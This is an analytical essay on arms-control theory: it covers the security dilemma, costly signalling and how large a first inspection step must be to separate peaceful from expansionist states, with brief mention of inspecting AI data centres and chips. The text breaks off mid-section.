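# Accepting intrusive inspection as a costly signal of benign intent

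## What an offer of inspection is meant to prove

In an intrusive inspection, a rival state or an international body sends people or installs devices inside a state's territory or facilities to check what it is doing. Governments mostly discuss this as a way to police weapons agreements, because inspectors who count missiles or walk through a factory may expose cheating. But a government may also accept inspection to show a suspicious rival that it has no aggressive plans. When the Soviet Union moved towards accepting on-site inspection in 1986, Western governments had to judge whether the move showed this. Governments would face the same problem today with a proposal to put inspectors in AI data centres or monitoring devices on AI chips.

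A government deciding whether to offer inspection knows that its rival's inspectors will probably see more than the agreement requires. The rival has to decide what the offer shows about the government's intentions. It can safely slow its own arming if only a peaceful state would have made the offer, but the offer gives it no reason to do so if a state planning to exploit it would have made the same one.

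### How two peaceful states become rivals

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for the problem that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. States have few such measures. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were half right, but tended to overlook that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

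This would do less harm if each government knew what the other wanted. The standard vocabulary for that uncertainty comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which sets out a theory of how states reassure each other. A security seeker, or "benign" state, prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative rival. An expansionist, or "hostile" state, has the opposite preference. Each government knows which of these two types its own state is but has to guess the other's type. Trust here means the probability that one state assigns to the other being a security seeker.

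Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, attach simple values to the outcomes:

| Outcome for the state | Security seeker | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperative rival | 1 | 2 |
| Neither side cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Suppose two security seekers each have a trust of 40 percent in the other, and each expects a benign rival to cooperate and a hostile one not to. Cooperating is then worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, and holding back is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. So both hold back and end up with 0, although both would prefer the top row, which is worth 2. With these values, a security seeker needs a trust of at least one half before it will cooperate. If being exploited were worth −4 instead of −1, as it might be for a country that a single surprise attack could ruin, the threshold would be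 80 percent.

Governments can make things worse by assuming that their good intentions are obvious. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a frightened rival looks the same as a guilty one. Governments can also make the opposite mistake and trust a hostile rival. Jervis points out that the British conciliated Hitler because they took him for a leader with legitimate and limited grievances, partly due to their beliefs about what had caused the First World War.

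So a government needs evidence about its particular rival, because a general resolution to be more or less trusting doesn't solve the problem. Offensive realists, a school in international relations theory, doubt that such evidence can ever be good enough, and conclude that states have to act on worst-case assumptions. Kydd and others think a peaceful state can usually take some action that a hostile one would not copy.

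### Cheap talk and costly signals

A security seeker can say that it is one, but an expansionist would say the same, because a rival that believed the claim would be easier to exploit. A claim like this, which either kind of state could make without sacrificing anything, is called cheap talk.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a crisis in which a threatened state can stand firm, back down, arm, look for new allies or strike first, and finds that an adversary's cheap talk can change beliefs about its intentions. A plausible reason is that hostile words provoke the last three responses, which the speaker would rather avoid. A promise of peace doesn't provoke them, so it seems the least likely kind of talk to persuade a rival.

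A used-car sale shows how an offer can be more convincing than an assurance. The seller knows whether the car is sound and the buyer doesn't. "It runs beautifully" is cheap talk, because the owner of a wreck would say it too. An offer to pay for all repairs during the first year is better evidence, because it costs the owner of a sound car very little and the owner of a wreck a great deal. Dealers' guarantees are one of the standard examples of an institution that grew up around this problem, according to *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the work behind that year's economics prize.

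Suppose the seller spends $500 on a glossy advertisement instead. The buyer learns nothing from it, because the advertisement costs the owner of the wreck the same $500. Both kinds of seller will advertise if doing so raises the price of a car by more than $500, and neither will if it doesn't.

A costly signal of intent is an action that reveals a state's intent because it would be more costly for a state with bad intent than for one with good intent. Even a large cost does not reveal intent if it is the same for both.

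Spence (1973) worked out the rule for education in *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, some applicants are worth a wage of 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Education doesn't make anyone better at the job. Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

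- A less productive applicant can have 1 without studying or 2 − *y\** with it, and stays away if *y\** is above 1.
- A more productive applicant can have 1 without studying or 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and studies if *y\** is below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating outcome, in which one type takes the step, the other doesn't, and the employer can tell them apart. If the requirement is 0.5, everybody studies, and if it is 3, nobody does. Both are pooling outcomes, in which the types act alike and the employer learns nothing. If studying cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them.

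For states, the difference in cost comes from what an expansionist gives up. In the table above, being exploited by a rival hurts both types equally. But if the rival cooperates, a security seeker gains 1 by cooperating rather than exploiting it, while an expansionist loses 1. Yoder and Haynes treat the expansionist's lost opportunity to exploit as the reason a benign state will always be somewhat more willing than a hostile one to take the risk. Kydd's central result has the same basis. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

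How much a signal should move the receiver depends on how many states of each type would send it. Go back to the government with a trust of 40 percent, and suppose that its rival now accepts an inspection that every security seeker would accept:

| Share of expansionists that would also accept | Trust after the rival accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Half | 57% |
| Nine in ten | 43% |
| All | 40% |

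If half of the expansionists accept inspection, the government's confidence that an accepting state is benign passes the 50 percent it needed to cooperate. If nine in ten accept, the government learns almost nothing from an acceptance, however painful the inspection was for the state that agreed to it.

Writers on foreign policy often use "costly signal" more loosely. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes leaders who tie their hands, so that their own public will punish them for breaking their word, from leaders who sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and defines costly signals by what the sender would lose by backing down. It includes sustained verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres, among signals whose costs the sender bears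 in instalments. This is a reasonable way to assess whether a government will keep a promise, but it leaves open whether an expansionist government would find the promise any harder to make. If an inspection regime costs a billion dollars a year whoever adopts it, the expense alone does not show that the government adopting it is benign.

If a government reliably rewards every cooperative step, hostile states have good reason to take such steps too, so those steps are weaker evidence of benign intent. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents this as a tension between getting cooperation now and learning whom to trust later. A government that announces generous concessions in return for inspection may get the inspection but learn little about the other state's intent from its agreement.

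### What inspection can tell a rival

States can learn a good deal about each other without permission through national means of verification, which they use from outside or in secret. These include satellites and other overhead imagery, interception of communications, and spies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that states have mostly limited arms they could monitor this way. The most successful limits between the world wars covered only the construction of large warships, which governments could check by espionage, and most Cold War agreements covered only weapons each side could monitor by itself.

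Intrusive inspection can serve as a signal because it needs the inspected state's consent. A foreign satellite needs no consent, so its passing overhead is no evidence of the state's intentions. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) discusses small satellites and AI as tools for monitoring arms agreements, and warns that the same information can be used to gain a military advantage. As outside observation improves, consenting to inspection of things it already covers reveals less, and probably proves less about the state's intentions.

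An agreed inspection can inform the rival, or protect it, in three ways.

- **Acceptance.** The state agreed to let inspectors in, and the rival can ask whether an expansionist would have done so.
- **Findings.** The inspectors see what is there: how many missiles, which machines, what the building is for.
- **Constraint.** Later cheating becomes harder to hide, so the state is less likely to try it and the rival gets more warning if it does.

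Acceptance is the main subject in what follows, but it is hard to assess without the other two.

Inspection findings give a rival imperfect evidence about the present. Inspectors can miss things, so a clean report lowers suspicion without removing it. What they do find may fit either a benign state or an expansionist one. Jervis remarks that "Criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests", and that Hitler built a line of forts just as France did. An expansionist state also needs defences, to hold one frontier while it attacks across another.

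Constraining a state through inspection can make its intentions less important. Coe and Vaynman argue that with enough monitoring, each side would detect any cheating at once and respond to it, so neither would need to trust the other or know whether it was expansionist. An expansionist state might then sign as well, if a well-policed agreement suited it better than an arms race. Its acceptance would prove nothing about its intentions, but its rival would still be safer while the inspections lasted. Someone judging an offer should therefore ask whether the safety is supposed to come from the inspectors' ability to catch cheating or from what the offer shows about the state that made it, since an offer can be strong in one respect and weak in the other.

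The signalling value of accepting inspection depends on how much the inspectors could find. Inspection burdens an expansionist government mainly because inspectors might uncover what it is hiding or stop what it plans to do. Inspectors who can visit only the sites that the host has chosen burden a hostile government about as little as a peaceful one.

Refusal is also evidence, but weaker than it looks. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned in trying to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow. A state's intelligence loss is what inspection reveals beyond the facts needed to check the agreement, and a security seeker facing a large loss may well refuse. Suppose that one in five security seekers would refuse for this reason, and that half of all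 expansionists would refuse. A refusal would then lower trust from 40 percent to 21 percent, which is a serious fall but far from proof of guilt.

Jervis thought that inspection could ease the security dilemma by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of danger, but that even a perfect system could not guarantee that the other side would not turn aggressive later. An expansionist state that has nothing to hide yet can admit inspectors this year with little sacrifice and throw them out when it is ready. For acceptance to distinguish expansionists from security seekers, it has to make such an expansionist give up something it wants now, while still being a risk that a frightened security seeker can bear.

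## Finding a first step that only a peaceful state would take

Suppose two governments distrust each other too much to agree on deep cuts in their forces, and one proposes that they first let each other's inspectors into a few bases. If the visits matter very little, a government that plans to cheat on the later cuts will agree to them too, because it gives up almost nothing and makes its rival less careful. If they matter a great deal, even a peaceful government may refuse, for fear of opening its bases to a rival that keeps its own closed. The proposal helps only if the visits matter enough to deter a cheater but not so much that they deter a peaceful government.

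Kydd built a two-state game to study this problem in a 2000 article and returned to it in chapter 7 of his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In a companion article, *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000), he put the old idea that trust grows from small gestures into mathematical form for groups with many members. In the two-state game, a gesture can also be too small.

### The game

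Each government's type, either security seeker or expansionist, is fixed before play begins. Each government knows its own type but not its rival's, and *t* denotes its trust in the rival. Both governments know the payoffs. The version of the game used here, from Yoder and Haynes, also gives both sides the same *t*.

Play then goes as follows.

1. Both governments choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or hold back. In the example, cooperating means opening the bases to inspectors.
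2. Each sees what the other did and revises its trust.
3. Both choose again, this time over the forces themselves, and the game ends.

The second round uses the payoffs from the earlier table: 2 for a type's favourite result, 1 for its second choice, 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 for being exploited. The first round multiplies these payoffs by α, the first-step stakes, which measures how much the first step matters relative to the second. If α is 0.25, a government that opens its bases to inspection while its rival keeps its own closed loses 0.25, compared with 1 if the rival exploits it over the forces in the second round.

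Nothing follows the second round, so an expansionist holds back there whatever it has learned. Holding back earns it 2 instead of 1 against a rival that cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 against a rival that doesn't. A security seeker will cooperate in the second round only if its trust has reached one half by then. So if two security seekers start with a trust of one third, they won't cut their forces unless something in the first round raises their trust to that level.

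How far the first round changes their minds depends on the share *q* of expansionists that also take the step. If every security seeker takes it, trust rises from *t* to *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*) by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A starting trust of one third rises to 50 percent if half of the expansionists take the step.

An expansionist has a reason to copy a security seeker. If taking the step would persuade a peaceful rival that the expansionist was peaceful too, the expansionist could exploit that rival in the second round and collect a payoff of 2.

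### How large the step has to be

The bounds in this section are derived from these payoffs, not taken from Kydd's formulas. The aim is a separating outcome in the first round, in which only security seekers take the step. Each security seeker then cooperates only with a rival that took it. This requires two conditions to hold.

An expansionist that copies a security seeker lowers its first-round payoff by α, whichever type of rival it faces. Against a security seeker, which will cooperate in the first round, it gets α instead of 2α. Against another expansionist, it gets −α instead of 0. In return, it has a probability *t* of facing a security seeker that it can exploit later for 2, an expected gain of 2*t*. So an expansionist will not copy if α is at least 2*t*.

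A security seeker loses α only if its rival is hostile. If the rival is peaceful, the security seeker gains α immediately, because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation, and another 2 in the second round. It takes the step if *t*(α + 2) is at least (1 − *t*)α. When trust *t* is below one half, this means α must be at most 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

Putting the two together, the step separates the types when

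2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

With a trust of one third, the range runs from 0.67 to 2. Here is what each type expects to earn over the whole game at three sizes of step, if its rival will treat the step as proof of peaceful intent:

| First-step stakes | Security seeker: takes the step | Security seeker: holds back | Expansionist: takes the step | Expansionist: holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
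| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

At 0.4, both types of state would rather take the step, so taking it doesn't show which type a state is. At 3, both would rather hold back. They choose differently only at 1, where the peaceful state takes the step and the other does not.

The bounds match all 18 predictions that Yoder and Haynes tabulate for their laboratory version of the game, which cover three levels of trust and six values of α. The money payoffs in that version are the same numbers with 1 added and the result divided by 3, which leaves incentives unchanged. At a trust of one third, for example, Yoder and Haynes predict separation when α is 0.8 or 1, but not when it is 0.6 or less, or when it is 2. Two combinations fall exactly on an edge of the range, where one type is indifferent: trust of one third with α at 2,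 and trust of one half with α at 1. Yoder and Haynes count the first as a failure to separate and the second as a success, and the algebra allows either.

Once trust reaches one half, the upper limit disappears, because a security seeker will then take a first step of any size. The lower limit remains and rises with trust. At a trust of two thirds, an expansionist will refuse the first step only if it matters at least 1.33 times as much as everything that follows. The lower limit rises because an expansionist that thinks its rival is probably peaceful also thinks it can probably exploit that rival, so it will give up more to win the rival's confidence.

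A small step can be convincing between bitter rivals for the same reason. When trust is at 10 percent, a hostile state doubts that it can exploit its rival, so it won't sacrifice much for the chance.

### What an observer would see outside the range

Outside the range, the game can end in three other ways, which Yoder and Haynes describe. The table gives the conditions for each under the payoffs used here.

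| Outcome | When it occurs | First round | What taking the step tells the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | α within the range | Only security seekers take the step | The state is a security seeker |
| Pooling on cooperation | Trust of at least one half, α below 2*t* | Both types take the step | Nothing |
| Mixed | Trust below one half, α below 2*t* | All security seekers and some expansionists take the step | The state is more likely to be a security seeker than before |
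| Pooling on refusal | Trust below one half, α above the range | Neither type takes the step | Nobody takes it |

**Pooling on cooperation.** Both types of state accept inspections in the first round, so accepting them builds no trust, although an observer may well think it does. Security seekers cooperate in the second round only because they trusted the rival enough from the start. Suppose that trust is two thirds and α is 0.4. An expansionist gives up 0.4 by admitting inspectors and gets a two-thirds chance of exploiting its rival for 2, which is worth 1.33. Every expansionist therefore accepts, and one security seeker in three then finds that its rival has cheated on the cuts.

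If the opening proposal is to open every military site in the country, and trust is low, neither state accepts. Peaceful and hostile states pool on refusal, meaning they behave the same way, so a refusal is no evidence that a state is hostile. This is the world offensive realists describe. If a government accepted anyway, contrary to the game's prediction, Yoder and Haynes expect its acceptance would be a highly credible signal of peaceful intent, because an expansionist government would have had even less reason to accept.

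**The mixed outcome** arises, for example, when trust is one third and α is 0.4. If no expansionist took the step, taking it would prove peaceful intent, so an expansionist could give up 0.4 for a one-third chance of winning 2, worth 0.67 on average. Some would therefore take it. But if all of them did, the step would leave trust at one third, no security seeker would cooperate in the second round, and copying would gain nothing. In the only stable result, some expansionists copy, but no more than half, because otherwise trust after the step would stay below the 50 percent that a security seeker needs. Security seekers respond to the step by cooperating in the second round only 60 percent of the time, so copying gains an expansionist 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4 on average, the same amount it gives up. The step therefore raises trust but does not prove peaceful intent. Some security seekers are exploited,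 and some pairs of security seekers miss out on the cuts even though both took the step.

In the mixed outcome, as in the separating one, every security seeker takes the step, so a refusal shows that a government is not a security seeker. Acceptance in the mixed outcome is only encouraging evidence of peaceful intent. Refusal is conclusive in the game because the game leaves out other reasons a peaceful state might have for keeping inspectors away, such as the intelligence loss that Iraq may have feared.

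When two peaceful states open their bases to each other and then cut their forces, an observer can't tell from their actions alone whether a hostile state would also have taken the first step. To judge whether that step was evidence of peaceful intent, the observer has to estimate what a hostile government would have given up by taking it and what it could have gained later by being believed.

Yoder and Haynes also note that, at every level of trust and every size of step, it is possible for both types to hold back in both rounds. If each government is sure that the other will refuse, refusing is the best reply. Kydd sets this case aside as unrealistic, arguing that two states which trust each other enough would not settle on the worse result when a better one was available. That seems reasonable for friendly states, but less obviously so for two governments with a history of rejecting each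 other's proposals. A well-sized offer could fail between them simply because both expected it to. Talk might help here. A government can't prove its intentions by announcing that it will open its bases next month, but the announcement can help a peaceful rival know which step to prepare for.

### Whether such a step always exists

Kydd makes a strong claim for the separating outcome in his 2005 book. In a passage that Yoder and Haynes quote, he writes that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", because they can always find a suitable set of costly signals.

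Offensive realists argue that a first step only a peaceful state would take rarely exists, if at all. Yoder and Haynes call this objection, which they credit to Montgomery and Rosato, a "Goldilocks problem". The argument is that a cooperative step leaves a peaceful state open to exploitation, so when states are frightened, any step that would convince the rival is too dangerous for a peaceful state to take. When states are not frightened, because exploitation is difficult or unlikely, a step is safe for everybody, and hostile states will also take it to hide their plans until a better opportunity comes. In either case the rival learns nothing about the other state's intentions.

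Kydd replies that a peaceful state is always a little more willing to take the risk than a hostile one, because the hostile state also has to give up its chance to exploit the rival. However frightened the two sides are, there is a first step small enough for the peaceful state to risk but still too large a sacrifice for the hostile state, given its slim chance of a later reward.

With the payoffs used here, the reply works because the upper bound is the lower bound divided by 1 − 2*t*, which makes it larger whenever there is any trust. Acharya and Ramsay's 2013 model, which seemed to support the offensive realists, doesn't help them. As Yoder and Haynes point out, that model lets states communicate only by cheap talk, so it doesn't cover costly signals.

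But the range narrows quickly as trust falls:

| Trust | Lower limit of α | Upper limit of α | Upper limit as a multiple of the lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 0.100 | 0.111 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 1.02 |

When trust is 10 percent, a first step that matters 0.18 times as much as the later round is too small to distinguish a peaceful state from a hostile one, and a step that matters 0.27 times as much is too dangerous for a peaceful state to take. No government can measure the stakes of an inspection that finely.

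The state would also have to know the level of trust. A step with α at 1 separates the types for any trust between 25 and 50 percent, so a planner who misjudges trust will probably still be inside the range. A step with α at 0.22 works only if trust is between 9 and 11 percent. If trust is 15 percent, the step is too small to deter all expansionists, and some will copy it. If trust is 8 percent, peaceful states will refuse to take it. The "Goldilocks" objection is therefore wrong about what is possible in the game, but it has considerable force as a claim about what governments can manage in practice, at least when they are deeply hostile. Kydd would answer that deeply hostile governments should start with smaller steps, which is true, but they would also have to judge trust more precisely.

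Dividing the later cuts in forces into instalments can make such a step easier to find. Suppose there are five equal instalments, and each side can see whether the other has completed one before it begins the next. An expansionist that has faked its way through the first step can then exploit its rival only once, over a fifth of the forces. Its best plan is to carry out four instalments honestly and cheat on the last, which earns it 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 instead of 2. At a trust of 10 percent, the lower limit of α drops from 0.20 to 0.12, while the upper limit stays at 0.25 because security seekers still expect the same total benefit from the cuts. The upper limit is now about twice the lower one, which gives a planner much more room. This arrangement depends on detecting cheating promptly, so inspection would have to continue after the first step.

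### When the two sides trust each other unequally

Rivals rarely trust each other equally. Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd relaxed the assumption of equal trust and found that the substantive results held. The sizes of the steps do change, though. The condition on each government's step depends on its own trust in its rival, because that trust determines how likely it thinks it is to be exploited or to find a victim.

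Suppose government A's trust in B is 40 percent and B's trust in A is 10 percent. For A's first step to be one that only a peaceful state would take, it has to matter between 0.8 and 4 times as much to A as the later round. B's first step has to matter between 0.20 and 0.25 times as much to B as the later round. These ranges don't overlap, so if each side opens the same number of equally sensitive bases, either A's step is too small to be convincing or B's is too dangerous for B to take. The more trusting side has to do more, so B should ask A for a larger step than B takes, and A should not necessarily take B's caution as a sign of bad faith.

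The order of moves matters for a similar reason. In the game both governments choose at the same moment, but a real government can often wait to see whether its rival goes first. Suppose A opens its bases in a way that proves to B that it is a security seeker. If B is an expansionist, it can then open its own bases at a cost of α and be sure of exploiting A for a payoff of 2, so it will copy A unless α is at least 2. A government that returns a concession after its rival has already shown itself to be peaceful is therefore usually offering much weaker evidence than the government that went first. Someone judging an offer of inspection should find out what the offering state believed about its rival at the time, because an offer made in fear of exploitation is stronger evidence than the same offer made to a rival already known to be peaceful.

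### What the result takes for granted

The payoffs in the table are convenient, but they are not innocent. To see what depends on them, put letters in their place. Let a security seeker value mutual cooperation at *m* and exploiting its rival at *x*. Let an expansionist value mutual cooperation at *M* and exploiting its rival at *X*. Both lose *L* if they are exploited. The same reasoning as before then gives

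*tX* / [(1 − *t*)*L* + *t*(*X* − *M*)] ≤ α ≤ *tm* / [(1 − *t*)*L* − *t*(*m* − *x*)].

If the denominator on the right is zero or negative, a security seeker will take a step of any size.

When trust is very low, most of the terms become negligible, and the range runs from roughly *tX*/*L* to roughly *tm*/*L*. Whether a separating step exists between bitter enemies therefore depends on whether peace is worth more to a security seeker than conquest is to an expansionist. In the table both values are 2, exactly at the dividing line, which is why the range exists at every level of trust but narrows so quickly.

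Small changes in either type's payoffs have large effects. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 to a security seeker instead of 2, the range of separating steps at a trust of 10 percent would run from 0.20 to 0.43, and a planner would have a reasonable chance of hitting it. If exploiting a rival were worth 3 to an expansionist instead of 2, there would be no separating step when trust was below 12.5 percent. At a trust of 10 percent, for example, the step would have to matter at least 0.27 to deter an expansionist but at most 0.25 to be acceptable to a security seeker.

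This qualifies Kydd's claim that peaceful states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are. Even if the two types lose equally from being exploited and only expansionists want to exploit, an expansionist with enough to win may be more willing to run the risk than a security seeker is. Kydd's 2000 article is more careful, because it makes reassurance conditional on trustworthy states being more willing to take risks than untrustworthy ones. Whether that holds depends on the rivalry. It may well fail if one successful deception would bring an expansionist a decisive and lasting advantage, while peace would bring a security seeker only some savings on its defence budget.

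The result also depends on the assumption that both types lose the same amount when exploited. Suppose instead that a security seeker loses 1.5 and an expansionist loses 1, perhaps because the expansionist keeps secret forces in reserve and so suffers less when its rival takes advantage of an open base. Then no step separates the types when trust is below 20 percent. If the expansionist loses more, perhaps because its plans depend on surprise and inspectors could spoil them, some step separates the types over a wider range of trust levels. This is probably the most important assumption for inspection, because states don't all lose the same things to inspectors.

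The game also assumes that both governments know the stakes and agree on what the first step is worth and what will follow it. In practice each side will have its own estimate. Because α compares the first step with the later round, that estimate can be wrong even if everyone judges the inspection itself correctly. If the later round turns out to matter more than anyone expected when the inspectors arrived, the first step was proportionally smaller than it seemed, and expansionists may have taken it.

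Finally, the game fixes each state's type at the start, but a government that shows it is a security seeker can't show that its successor will be one. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that an expansionist government will replace a peaceful one before the second round. Then even a first step that only a peaceful state would take can raise trust only to 75 percent. That is still enough for cooperation with these payoffs, but not for a state that could be ruined by a single surprise attack, which needed 80 percent trust in the earlier example.

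A game with only two moves, cooperate or hold back, also leaves out most of what negotiators argue about. An inspection agreement can cover two sites or two hundred, with a day's warning or a month's, for one visit or for twenty years. This makes inspection easier to adjust to the required size than an all-or-nothing gesture, because a government that finds an offer too dangerous can ask for fewer sites and one that finds it too small to be convincing can ask for more. The adjustment isn't smooth, though, because the first visit to a secret factory may reveal most of what the host wanted to hide, and the tenth may add very little.

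## Counting what inspection costs the state that accepts it

The game in the last section included only one disadvantage of opening a base to inspectors, the risk that the rival would keep its own bases closed. A government that admits inspectors has other losses even if the rival behaves perfectly. In a 1951 study that Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the CIA expected that inspectors who came to count forces would also learn about the quality of weapons, standards of training, the upkeep of equipment and the state of the economy, which it called "collateral" information.

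Some of these losses may be larger for an honest state than for one that plans to cheat. If so, peaceful governments will refuse inspections that hostile ones could accept.

### Four ways of paying

Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands combines two questions: when the sender pays, and whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, separates them and gets four kinds of cost. He writes mostly about threats, where the doubt is whether a state will fight. With inspection the doubt is whether it will keep an agreement, so the definitions need a small change:

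- **Sunk costs.** The state pays at once and can't recover the payment, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs.** The state pays over time, again whatever it does.
- **Hands-tying costs.** The state pays later, and only if it breaks its word.
- **Reducible costs.** The state pays at once but earns the money or goodwill back if it keeps its word.

Most real signals combine more than one kind of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the special storage at existing airbases in Europe was a sunk cost of about $384 million in all. The United States also pays instalment costs, which he estimates at about $260 million a year to maintain one base with 20 warheads. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut ones.

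The four kinds of cost help show whether an expansionist would bear more than a security seeker, but they don't settle it. A state that plans to break the agreement expects to bear the hands-tying costs and not to recover the reducible ones. Sunk costs fall on both types alike, unless the inspectors expose something that matters more to one of them. Instalment costs may even be lower for a state that plans to cheat, because a government that means to expel the inspectors after two years expects to bear them for two years, while one that means to keep the agreement expects to bear them for twenty. This makes CSET's classification of verification as an instalment cost less reassuring.

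Applied to inspection, the sorting looks roughly like this:

| What the host loses | Kind of cost | Who loses more |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Sunk at the first visit, then instalments | Whoever has more at the site, which may be the honest state |
| The location of targets | Mostly sunk | The militarily weaker state, whatever its intentions |
| Commercial advantage | Instalments | Neither type, except that a state planning to leave early pays less |
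| Domestic support | Partly reducible | A state that breaks the agreement, if its public minds |
| The option to cheat | Hands-tying | The cheat |

An honest state can still have secrets that inspection would expose. Between the world wars, Britain had no plan of attack to hide, but it opposed inspection of its forces partly because they were weak. In a 1932 paper quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers also worried that France would see how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

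An inspector who visits a missile site learns its location, which an enemy could use to target it. The host can move a mobile launcher afterwards, but not a silo or a command bunker. Accepting this loss of secrecy is a poor indicator of benign intent, because the loss probably matters more, if anything, to a peaceful state than to an aggressive one. A state that expects to be attacked needs its forces to survive a first strike, while a state planning to strike first can hope to launch most of its own before anyone targets them.

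Inspection visits interrupt production, and inspectors may see manufacturing processes that a competitor would like to copy. Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspectors is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming. The loss of industrial secrets can matter more than that budget, especially where private companies hold most of the secrets, as in AI.

**Domestic opposition.** Generals, manufacturers and legislators may all object to foreign inspectors, and the leader who admits them loses support at once. If the agreement works, the leader regains some of that support by having been right. Quek describes the same pattern for a government that raises taxes for defence and is vindicated when a war comes. A leader who breaks the agreement can't regain support this way, although this matters little to a ruler who never had to persuade anyone. Vaynman argues that when leadership transitions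 or social unrest create uncertainty, states that had expected a rival to deceive them may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

Of all the losses from accepting inspection, losing the option to cheat best separates benign states from others, because a state that never meant to cheat gives up little. It still gives up something, since a security seeker might like to keep a few weapons hidden in case its rival is hiding some too.

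### Adding an intelligence loss to the game

The first-step game can show how these losses change what acceptance and refusal mean. The extension below is this report's own, not Kydd's or Yoder and Haynes's. It assumes that any state that opens its bases suffers an intelligence loss *e*, whatever its type and whatever its rival does. For simplicity, the loss is the same for both types.

In the earlier case, with trust of one third and first-step stakes α of 0.4, the step was too small to separate the types. If the rival treats the step as proof of peaceful intent, a security seeker gains 0.53 by taking it and an expansionist gains 0.27. Each type will take the step only if its gain is larger than *e*.

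| Intelligence loss | Security seeker's net gain from the step | Expansionist's net gain | Who is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 | Both |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | Both |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | −0.13 | Only the security seeker |
| 0.6 | −0.07 | −0.33 | Neither |

So any loss between 0.27 and 0.53 separates the types. In general, when trust is *t*, the loss has to satisfy

2*t* − α ≤ *e* ≤ 2*t* − α + 2*t*α.

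Accepting inspection can signal benign intent even when it imposes the same loss on both types of state, because they gain different amounts from the first step. A security seeker gains about twice as much as an expansionist, which also gives up a chance to exploit its rival straight away, so an equal loss wipes out the expansionist's gain first. A used-car seller's expensive advertisement told the buyer nothing because it cost every seller the same and every seller gained equally from it.

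A peaceful state that would lose 0.6 by accepting inspection refuses it. An expansionist would refuse too, so the refusal is not evidence of either type. But a rival that believes the loss is only 0.4 will wrongly conclude that the state is expansionist.

When trust *t* is below one half, a security seeker will also refuse any first step that involves a loss greater than 2*t*, however small its other stakes. That limit is 0.67 at a trust of one third and 0.2 at a trust of 10 percent, so the governments most afraid of each other can risk revealing the least.

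Exposing secrets also leaves a security seeker worse off than accepting more inspection without intelligence loss. It expects 0.27 from the whole game with α at 0.4 and an intelligence loss of 0.4, but 0.67 with α at 1 and no intelligence loss, and the step separates the types in both cases. A government designing an offer should generally protect its unrelated secrets and put more of the weapons covered by the agreement under inspection.

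The two types can lose different amounts, since at these values the game requires only that the security seeker lose no more than 0.53 and the expansionist at least 0.27. An inspection in which an honest host loses 0.1 and a host with a hidden programme loses 0.5 comfortably meets both conditions, and this is the kind worth looking for.

### When enough inspection is too much

In the game, the intelligence loss is fixed, but what inspectors learn can also make an attack on the host more attractive. Coe and Vaynman model this danger, which they call the transparency–security trade-off.

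In one model of arms control, one state could arm and another could monitor it. Without an agreement, the first state arms and the second may respond by attacking or by arming too, which wastes resources on both sides. An agreement saves those resources, and the monitoring state can use some of them to reward the other for not arming. The agreement then has to pass two tests.

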